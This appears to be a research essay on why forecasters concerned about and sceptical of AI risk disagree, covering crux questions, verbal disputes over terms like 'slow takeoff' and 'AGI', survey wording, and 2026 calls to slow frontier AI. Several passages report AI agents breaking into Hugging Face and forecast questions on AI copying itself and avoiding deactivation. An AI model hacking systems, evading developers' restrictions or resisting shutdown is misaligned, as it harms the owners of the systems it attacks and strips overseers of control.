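The real participants were very different from Alice and Bob. The table shows the value of some of the leading questions to the median member of each group, as a share of the value of a crystal ball.

| What would happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
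| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

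The two groups were uncertain about different things. Concerned participants tended to expect dangerous AI unless someone solved alignment, so news about alignment could change their forecasts a great deal. An agreed theoretical solution would have cut their median estimate to 2%. The same news would not have changed the sceptics' forecasts, because most of them doubted that AI systems would seek power and thought that killing every human would be very hard even for a system that did. The sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies were coming and whether real AI systems behaved badly. They generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, which is why the evaluator's finding mattered to both groups.

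The groups also trusted different experts. Apart from one question with a deadline in 2070, each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers that "they seem to think very differently to me", and saw no reason to follow them if they changed their views. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was mere deference. They think each group expected its own experts to change their minds only if something important had happened, but didn't trust the other side's experts to do the same. Learning whether alignment researchers had changed their minds would therefore, on average, move the groups further apart. If the researchers grew less worried, the concerned participants would move towards the sceptics, but neither side expected that. If it didn't happen, the concerned participants would become more worried.

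Some popular subjects of debate turned out to be worth nothing to the median person in either group. They included whether the United States economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. The groups also disagreed about the chance of explosive growth, which the organisers defined as at least one year of world growth above 15% by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk, too. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI strong enough to produce it would be dangerous, while others reasoned that people could get that much economic value only from AI they had under control. People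 have argued for years about whether AI will bring explosive growth, and these answers suggest that they should spend more of that time on what it would imply.

These rankings come from very few people, many of them forecasting quickly on unfamiliar subjects, and the sample was too small for the organisers to reliably tell many of the questions apart. The hour-long forecasts also sometimes differed from the ten-minute ones. The concerned group at first treated two escalating incidents in which AI killed people as a sign of much greater danger, with a median estimate of 37% if they happened, but that median fell to 17% after an hour's thought.

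### The 2030 questions so far

Most of the deadlines are still four years away, but some events already bear on the questions. One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The organisers counted hacking and attempts to get round developers' restrictions as such behaviour. The median forecast was 30% among the concerned group and 5% among the sceptics. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which seems to meet the condition about behaviour. Whether the developers tried to disable the system could be disputed, since stopping a test or pausing a training run does not obviously count. In 2023, the two groups estimated that a yes would raise the concerned group's median risk estimate to 30% and the sceptics' to 0.2%.

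The attack bears less directly on the best shared crux. METR's investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during that incident, whereas answering the crux would require an evaluator to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The answer may also depend on the detailed criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that one of them was much harder than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, and thought that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

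Participants also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the medians were 10% for the concerned group and 20% for the sceptics. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 make those figures look low, though whether the manuscripts count depends on the exact criteria. But the median sceptic had expected to learn nothing about the risk from the answer, and the median concerned participant had rated it only 0.29% as informative as a crystal ball. Both groups probably underestimated AI's mathematical ability, but by their own account neither has much reason to change its view of the danger.

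### Looking for better questions

The poor results may partly reflect poor questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another method the institute had been testing for finding questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each one for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked what would change the estimate further if that event happened, building a branching tree. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions precise enough for a forecaster to answer. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk.

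McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

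The best new question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. It was worth 6.34% of a crystal ball on average, while the best platform question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, was worth 0.28%. Another strong question was about officials using AI to shut people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

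The questions were nine times as informative, but the base was low, because people who write questions for platforms usually choose events that are interesting in themselves and aren't trying to predict extinction by 2100. There were also only eight forecasters, so one person's unusual answers could change an average a good deal. All eight were relatively sceptical about the risk, so the scores show what would inform sceptics. McCaslin and colleagues did find some sign that the experts, who were much more worried, valued questions about alignment more highly. The method is also expensive, and they suggest writing only one or two questions for each interview in future. Still, the result is direct evidence that researchers can pose better questions if they aim to.

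### The search for near-term disagreements

Another attempt to find cruxes was a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini took part. They found no strong disagreements about the near future, though they still disagreed wildly about the long term. The workshop led to the joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors.

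Agreement on near-term forecasts makes the two groups more likely to recommend the same policies, but it also makes near-term events unlikely to settle their dispute. Two people who give the same odds to every near-term event can't expect any of those events, on average, to bring their views closer. They may have to wait for events on which their forecasts differ, and by then the decisions that depend on the answer may be urgent.

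The joint essay in Asterisk called for measurements that would show which future was coming before it arrived, and its six writers said they were working on some together. Such measurements need to track something short of strong AGI on which the two groups' odds already differ. One candidate is the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. Even this candidate needs a more precise definition. One reader asked the *AI 2027* team whether AI that handled 60–70% of research tasks, while people still supplied the new ideas, would be enough to set off the intelligence explosion they expected. Another candidate is the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, which both groups think is important but estimate differently.

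A test that both sides accept may concern a peripheral part of each side's theory, a problem that consciousness researchers have already met. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains that researchers with very different theories may have to settle for experiments on which every theory makes some prediction. A measurement that both AI groups accept could be marginal in the same way, and the group whose prediction failed could give up the prediction and keep its theory.

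### Whether cruxes multiply

Critics of this approach can point out that every crux seems to produce more cruxes. Among concerned participants who agreed that the evaluator's finding would matter, some would worry more because dangerous AI would have come sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because someone had caught it in time. To settle what the finding means, they would first have to settle whether governments act on warnings. If each question splits into two like this, researchers may end up with more disagreements than they started with.

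Measuring the cruxes is a partial reply, because it lets researchers drop most of the list. The project produced figures for 37 questions, some of them versions of the same one, and only seven were worth at least 1% of a crystal ball to the median member of either group. Knowing which seven questions matter makes the long list more useful than a short one without that information.

Ending a large disagreement would still require resolving many cruxes. If each one removed 5.35% of the remaining gap, it would take 13 to halve it, since 0.9465 to the power of 13 is about 0.49. Real cruxes would close less of it because their answers are correlated. If AI can avoid deactivation, it is also more likely to write and release software without permission, so learning the second after the first would add less. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks no single question is likely to close a large gap,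 because people who knew of one would probably disagree less already. That is a reason to expect this kind of progress to be slow, but it doesn't show that it will stop.

### Whether answers come too late

Funders and governments have to make many of their choices before 2030. The safety requirement from the worked example, with a gain of 9 and a cost of 1, shows when it is worth waiting for an answer. The person with a 25% estimate expects the requirement to be worth (10 × 0.25) − 1 = 1.5 units if she acts now. If she waits, there is a 20% chance that her estimate will fall to 6.2%, below the 10% threshold, and she will do nothing. Otherwise it will rise to 29.7% and the requirement will be worth 1.97 units. Waiting is therefore worth

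0.8 × 1.97 = 1.576 units.

The answer adds only about 0.08 units. If waiting loses her more than about 5% of the requirement's value, she should act now. The sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' companion example has even less reason to wait, because the answer would move this person from 1% to either 3.37% or 0.41%, both well below the threshold. Even one of the best available questions for changing someone's beliefs can have no effect on what they should do.

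Researchers can reply that the answers needn't arrive all at once. Forecasts about a crux change as evidence comes in, and a funder can follow them from year to year. Researchers can also agree now on what to do if a particular event happens, which is useful even for events that score badly as cruxes. Sceptics thought there was only about a 0.25% chance of two escalating incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large numbers of people, so learning whether this would happen would change their estimate little on average. But if it happened, their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. By the threshold rule, they would then support any measure whose gain was more than 76 times its cost, compared with about 1,000 times before. A government that had settled its response in advance would not need to argue about it during the crisis.

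### Whether worldviews reduce to cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions from long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than they are.

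One concerned participant, Teshi, described the difference as a choice of starting point. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose neither side knows anything about the individual steps and gives each one a 50% chance. If four things must go wrong, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If three must go right, the chance of survival is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the risk is 87.5%. The two estimates are more than 80 percentage points apart, even though both sides are equally ignorant about every step. Research on any one step would move both estimates, but most of the gap comes from how the two sides set up the calculation.

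Even so, each side's way of setting up the calculation is a claim about how to predict, and people can check how well a method has predicted in the past. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected one in 2030. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer, which fits Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did.

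Better questions can also reveal part of a worldview that a single probability doesn't show. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk occurring. Someone with good reasons to think AI will never want to harm people and someone who has seen no convincing argument either way might both put the risk at 1%, but only the second should expect to change that figure quickly when a demonstration comes.

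Most of the questions fall due in 2030, when the two groups' short-term forecasts can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much more the better group's forecasts for 2100 should then be trusted. That probably depends on what the group was right about. The groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed much more about whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, and correctly forecasting the speed of AI progress is weak evidence that a group is right about that.

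## Changes of vocabulary and framing

Researchers can appear to converge, or to change their minds, when they have only changed their words. For example, someone who measured interest in the field by counting the names used for it in titles would see "global priorities research" decline and "macrostrategy" grow, even if the same people had kept working on the same problems.

A shared phrase can also hide a disagreement. Two researchers may both say that "alignment is unsolved", one because today's models sometimes ignore instructions and the other because nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people. They would give the same answer in a survey, but the first might be satisfied with better testing while the second might want to stop development. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls this verbal agreement, the counterpart of a verbal dispute.

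His opening example of a verbal dispute comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves along the trunk, keeping the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

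### Chalmers's elimination test

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so asking each side for a definition may not show whether their dispute is verbal. Chalmers suggests doing without the word:

1. Ban the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without those words that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and the two sides can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

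The second step needs the most care, since any two people disagree about something. Roughly, the new sentence is part of the old dispute if both sides would accept the original claim once they agreed the sentence was true, and reject the claim once they agreed the sentence was false. For example, two people who dispute whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) already exists might try the sentence "some AI system can do any office job as well as a good employee". If agreeing on whether that sentence is true would settle their argument about AGI either way, they have found what they were arguing about.

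Chalmers rules out sentences that would settle a dispute only by settling what a word means. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way most useful to science, but that disagreement is still about the word "planet".

If the new sentence contains another doubtful term, the two people ban that term too and repeat the test. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers gives each meaning of X a number. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask whether they disagree about either. The result holds only for the people who took the test, because one pair of researchers may have a verbal dispute about AGI while another pair, using the same sentences, has a real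 one.

The test can fail when the banned word is so basic that nobody can express the disagreement without it. Suppose two researchers agree on every fact about a future run by AI systems, but only one of them thinks it would be good. If they ban "good" and every other moral word, they may have no way to state their disagreement, even though it is real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, and he treats the test as a guide to unclear cases, not as a definition. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, miss some of philosophers' verbal disputes.

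### "Slow takeoff"

"Takeoff" is AI's change from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed instead to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

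The same events can have different names under the two definitions. If output doubled in four years, then doubled again in one, and AI was overwhelmingly powerful by the end, the takeoff would have lasted about five years. Christiano would call it slow, but it would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

Many people understood the term in neither sense. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Raemon admits to having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. Christiano's followers meant something closer to "smooth". Raemon weakly expects that a smooth takeoff would on average take less time than a sudden one, because developers would be using AI to improve AI throughout. Raemon complains that the word had wasted a lot of time on the forum and would mislead policymakers, and proposes "smooth"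 and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard" instead. One reader agreed with the complaint but had always taken "fast" to refer to the slope of the curve.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff. If a smooth path and a sudden one both reach human-level AI on the same date, AI is more capable on the smooth path until then. Davidson's framework drops the two words.

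Banning "slow" and "fast" shows that some of these disputes were verbal. Someone who took "slow takeoff" to mean "AI will arrive late" could object to it and still agree with Christiano about every date. But people who expect a sudden takeoff also reject the claim that world output will double over four years before it doubles over one, which uses neither word. This disagreement affects what governments should do, because they will see AI change the economy dramatically before the most dangerous systems exist if the claim is true, and may see little warning if it is false.

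Yudkowsky (2021), an AI researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected to another phrase, Christiano's description of slow takeoff as meaning a larger impact on the world, sooner. Christiano had reasoned that the main disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligent AI existed. Yudkowsky called the description disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from 2021.

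Two researchers can each correctly say that they expect large effects from AI sooner than the other does. Suppose one expects AI to double world output between 2036 and 2040 and superintelligence to arrive in 2041, while the other expects ordinary growth until superintelligence arrives in 2034. The first expects large effects to begin five years before superintelligence and the second expects none until it arrives, but the second expects them two years earlier by the calendar. The argument about "sooner" disappears once each researcher says what they are counting from, but they still disagree about whether AI will transform the economy before superintelligence.

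The test also requires both sides to take part. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a view like that of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The paper notes that Altman usually says only "slow takeoff", and explains that it adds "continuous" because he likely means that.

### "AGI"

The joint *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* essay of November 2025 says that different uses of "strong AGI" had caused substantial confusion. It therefore defines the term, using the phrase "humans in the cloud", before stating any agreement about it.

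Part of the agreement that strong AGI would not be a normal technology follows from the definition. When machines take over old tasks, an AI system that can learn new work as well as the best people can move to new tasks as quickly as they can, so the usual reason for expecting gradual change no longer applies. Almost anyone could accept this argument, and the definition moved the disagreement to whether and how such systems will come about.

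Even with the definition, the two groups may mean slightly different things. Asterisk reports that Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think that developers will need feedback from the real world to build it. If a company announced in 2028 that a model it had never released matched the best people on every laboratory test, *AI 2027* might call this strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor might say that nobody can tell until the model has done real work. If both groups stopped using the term, they could still disagree about whether an AI system trained without feedback from real-world use will do almost any job as well as the best people. That disagreement is about the world, and it is easier to investigate than one about what the term means.

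Forecasts also differ because they define AGI differently. In July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has a higher bar. If a newspaper reported the first date one month and the second the next, both as "forecasters' date for AGI", forecasters would seem to have moved their estimate four years later.

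The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is harder to diagnose. According to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. The newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) that the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was. All of them could look at the same two ARC-AGI scores, so the scores alone don't explain the dispute. They might disagree about whether the extra software behind the higher score counts as part of Astra, which comes close to a question about words. Or they might disagree about how much of an ordinary employee's work Astra can do, which is a factual question that someone could test.

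Stating a definition doesn't guarantee agreement either. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. AGI already existed according to 22.3% of respondents, while 3.9% said it was impossible and 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and the report second-hand, but the same definition could easily divide people, since "a wide range" might mean most office work or only what a good student can do on paper.

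Sometimes people need to settle what a word means even though their dispute is verbal. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples. If a government required any company with AGI to hold a licence, lawyers would have to argue about what "AGI" means, and the outcome would cost someone money. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about human-level AI is similar, because how the panelists use the definition will decide the answer.

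There is also a deeper objection to calling such arguments empty. *Disagreements*, an introduction to the philosophy of disagreement, describes the view that some such disputes are negotiations over the best use of a contested term. Marcus could accept every fact about Astra and still argue that "AGI" should mean something more, because people will relax once they hear that AGI has arrived and the world hasn't changed. That argument is substantive, but it is about how people will react to a word. He could make the same point without the word, by arguing that people should prepare for something much more capable than Astra.

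### Wording in surveys

The largest known effect of wording on AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which had 352 respondents who had published at two leading conferences. The survey described machines outperforming people in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that machines working without help can do any task to a higher standard, and at a lower cost, than people can. Full automation of labour is achieved when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

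The newest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the years by which respondents thought each event 50% likely. The table compares them with those from the two previous surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
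| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the first figure. The difference between the columns looks like a reasoning mistake. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do all the tasks in every occupation, so full automation should not come much later, let alone half a century later.

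*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the difference as real, on the grounds that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the definition AI Impacts used covers only whether machines *could be built* to do the work, so respondents who had deployment in mind were answering a different question. In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that respondents might expect people to keep at least one job for humans, and wished for clarifying questions. He quotes the researchers' view that, if the two terms refer to the same event, the difference would seem to be an effect of framing. Portfolio reports that the researchers still find the size of the difference unclear.

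With both terms banned, a follow-up question could be, "Which occupation will machines still be unable to do in 2050, and which of its tasks will they fail at?" Someone might answer that a judge has to be a person whom the law can hold responsible, and that this is not a task. That would be a good reason to give a later date. Someone who could name no such job would probably bring the two dates together. AI Impacts asked only some participants about high-level machine intelligence, so the published dates can't show how many people would respond in each way.

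The answer matters for how analysts report the results. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two wordings, and finds that the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. If the two wordings describe one event, combining them balances out two biased ways of asking. If they describe two events, the combined forecast is about neither. It could also move when nobody had changed their mind. With half the respondents answering each question in the newest survey, a simple average of the two dates would be 2070. With three quarters answering the question about tasks, it would be

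(0.75 × 2042) + (0.25 × 2098) = 2056.

Comparing answers to the same question across surveys avoids mistaking a change of question for a change of opinion. Between the last two surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 5 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 18 years earlier, so they did come to expect AI sooner. Comparing the 2023 date for occupations with the newest date for tasks would give a change of 74 years. The respondents can also differ between surveys. For the newest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in any of six venues, and analysed 1,580 replies.

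An organisation can also change a question when it reports the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the chance its experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030 in a launch report that it later corrected. The experts had in fact predicted that 23% of the panel would *say* that progress had been rapid.

People's answers can also seem inconsistent only because the questions differ. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio compares this with a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone may think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more, day to day, about fake news.

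### The 30% and 40% result

The 2023 adversarial collaboration is the clearest case of agreement appearing when the question changed. The two groups stayed far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but when the organisers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues defined severe harm as human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

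This is real agreement because both groups answered the same precise question. The organisers had said which outcomes counted as "severe", so the groups didn't need to share a sense of the word. The result should also change how outsiders see the sceptics, who doubted that AI would wipe out humanity this century but did not think it was safe.

But the agreement doesn't carry over to the original question, because the organisers had changed both the period and the outcomes. The sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Suppose the sceptics' risk were exactly the same every year. Their chance of severe harm by 2100 would be

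1 − 0.7^(77/1000) = 2.7%.

The concerned group's estimate would be more than 20%, so the two groups would still disagree widely about the broader set of outcomes this century.

How much the agreement helps therefore depends on how long a policy lasts. By the threshold rule, someone at 30% supports a measure if its gain is more than 2.3 times its cost, and someone at 40% supports it if the gain is more than 1.5 times the cost. Both groups should support a measure with a ratio of 3 that would prevent every kind of severe harm for a thousand years, but hardly any policy could do that. For a measure that prevents only an existential catastrophe by 2100, the two groups would need ratios as far apart as before.

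The same project also found a gap of 405 years between the groups' median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. This gap may exaggerate their disagreement. One reader asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into AIs. If some participants counted those cases and others didn't, part of the gap comes from different definitions of displacement. Asking participants for the year in which AI systems could overrule any human government would probably better measure the remaining disagreement.

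### New concepts as progress

A change of vocabulary can also improve a concept rather than just rename it. Philosophers call doing this deliberately conceptual engineering, and sciences have often advanced by it. Chalmers, who is generally wary of arguing about concepts, accepts that mathematicians made real progress when they worked out the concept of a limit, which let them define continuity and derivatives precisely. He attributes the progress to finding a mathematical property that could do all these jobs, and he recommends a similar approach to any disputed term. Researchers can list the jobs they want the concept to do and look for what does each one, instead of arguing about what X really is.

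Separating the shape of a takeoff from its date was progress of this kind, because while "slow" covered both, nobody could clearly ask how they were related. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a continuous takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon than if it arrives late, and that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. It concludes that it is worth giving up some time now to gain time later. People may reject this argument, but it could not be stated clearly without the distinction. "Sign uncertainty" was useful in a similar way. Once Muehlhauser had separated the chance of doing harm from the chance of doing nothing, he could work out what a funder lost because of the risk of harm.

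Researchers can tell such cases from a change of label by asking whether the new wording changes any forecast, recommendation or crux. Replacing "global priorities research" with "macrostrategy" changes none of them. Replacing "slow" with "smooth" changes none of them for Christiano, but it changes the forecast a policymaker takes away from him. Defining "strong AGI" produced a new crux, which is whether AI needs real-world feedback to reach that level.

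A changed forecast does not by itself show that a new wording adds anything. Switching from "every task" to "every occupation" moved the researchers' date by 56 years, and nobody knows whether that reflects a belief or a reaction to the phrase. The simplest test is to show the same person both questions together. If she still gives different dates and can say what would happen between them, the new wording has captured something the old one missed.

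## How false claims of progress and of churn arise

People sometimes report progress in AI macrostrategy when there has been none. They also report churn, meaning repeated changes of position without any gain in knowledge, when researchers had good reasons to change or never changed at all. Most of these errors come from using evidence about one kind of convergence to draw a conclusion about another.

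### False progress

Readers can easily mistake agreement on a slogan for agreement on what to do. Suppose five people all say that AI companies should slow down, and the longest delays they would accept are 0, 1, 2, 12 and 60 months. The person at 0 thinks companies are already slow enough if they test their models properly. All five can use the slogan sincerely because it doesn't specify the length of the delay. A journalist can truthfully report that they all want a slowdown, but if she adds that they want 15 months on average, four of the five would reject that delay. Applying Chalmers's elimination test, which here means banning the phrase "slow down", would make them give their numbers.

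People also mistake agreement on low-stakes measures for agreement on strategy, mainly because they count measures instead of weighing them. Suppose nine of ten proposals would each improve the outcome by 1 unit, while the tenth would change it by 100 units for better or worse. Two groups that agree on the nine and disagree on the tenth agree on 90% of the proposals but on only 9/109, or about 8%, of what is at stake. Joint statements make this worse when they leave out the tenth proposal so that everyone can sign. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* writers carefully qualified their conclusion in Asterisk, saying that they agreed more than they disagreed "at least in the next few years", but people can easily drop that phrase when they repeat the conclusion.

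A reworded question can make it look as if people have changed their minds. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 want AI companies to stop, 40 want them to go slower without stopping, and 30 want neither. If a pollster asks whether companies should stop, 30 will say yes. If the pollster later asks whether companies should go slowly enough for safety research to keep up, 70 will say yes. Forty people will seem to have become more cautious, though none has changed their mind. The pollster can avoid this by asking both questions both times.

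### False churn

When new facts lead someone to reverse their advice, readers tend to assume that the person's principles have changed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that the 2023 calls to pause or slow AI made little sense but that companies must slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defends both views by asking what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023, he argues, could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, his rule has always been to slow down when the time would be useful, and only the facts have changed.

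That defence is weaker if Amodei made up the rule afterwards, because a rule chosen in hindsight can make any reversal look consistent. An outsider would want to find the same condition in something he wrote in 2023. He also describes part of the shift as a change of mind, saying he became convinced only over the last few months that investing in safety was not enough.

Anthropic has also changed its rule without visibly changing its actions. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. It was building models both before and after the announcement. Someone who watched only its actions would have seen stability, even though it had given up a promise to stop under certain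 conditions.

A change in forecast can be mistaken for a change in strategy. Under the threshold rule, a researcher who lowers her probability of a catastrophe from 40% to 25% should still support a measure whose threshold is 10%. One who goes from 12% to 8% should drop it, even though her revision is smaller. Similarly, if a safeguard takes five years to build and a forecaster in 2026 moves the arrival of dangerous AI from 2029 to 2031, the advice is still to start at once.

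New entrants can make a field seem to have lost its consensus. Suppose six researchers put the probability of some risk at 40, 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60%, and two more join them, at 5% and 95%. The range grows from 20 points to 90 although nobody has moved. Some other measures hardly register the newcomers:

| | Six researchers | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 points | 90 points |
| Standard deviation | 6.8 points | 23.3 points |
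| Gap between the quartiles | 12 points | 16 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The effect on recommendations depends on the decision's threshold for acting. If the threshold is 10%, all of the original six favored acting, but the group of eight is not unanimous because the newcomer at 5% objects. If it is 50%, a 3–3 split becomes a 4–4 split.

This may partly explain Muehlhauser's impression in 2021 that consensus had fallen. Conversely, if the two outliers leave, perhaps because they are tired of losing arguments, the range falls back to 20 points and the field appears to have made progress. Following the same people over time avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't show which group was the better one to ask. If the first six had all learned the subject from the same teacher, their narrow range was misleading, and the newcomers gave a truer picture of how uncertain the question is.

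### The calls to slow down in 2026

People are now most likely to make these mistakes about slowing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In 2021 Muehlhauser found no consensus on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower progress, Anthropic had delayed a model, and two members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence. Someone could easily mistake these events for convergence in the field.

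Most of this happened within a few months. When Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its story *The end of voluntary pauses*. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei linked to it when he adopted the phrase in September. He gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

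Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing progress did not mean halting it. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

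Within two days, other heads of large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together. The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

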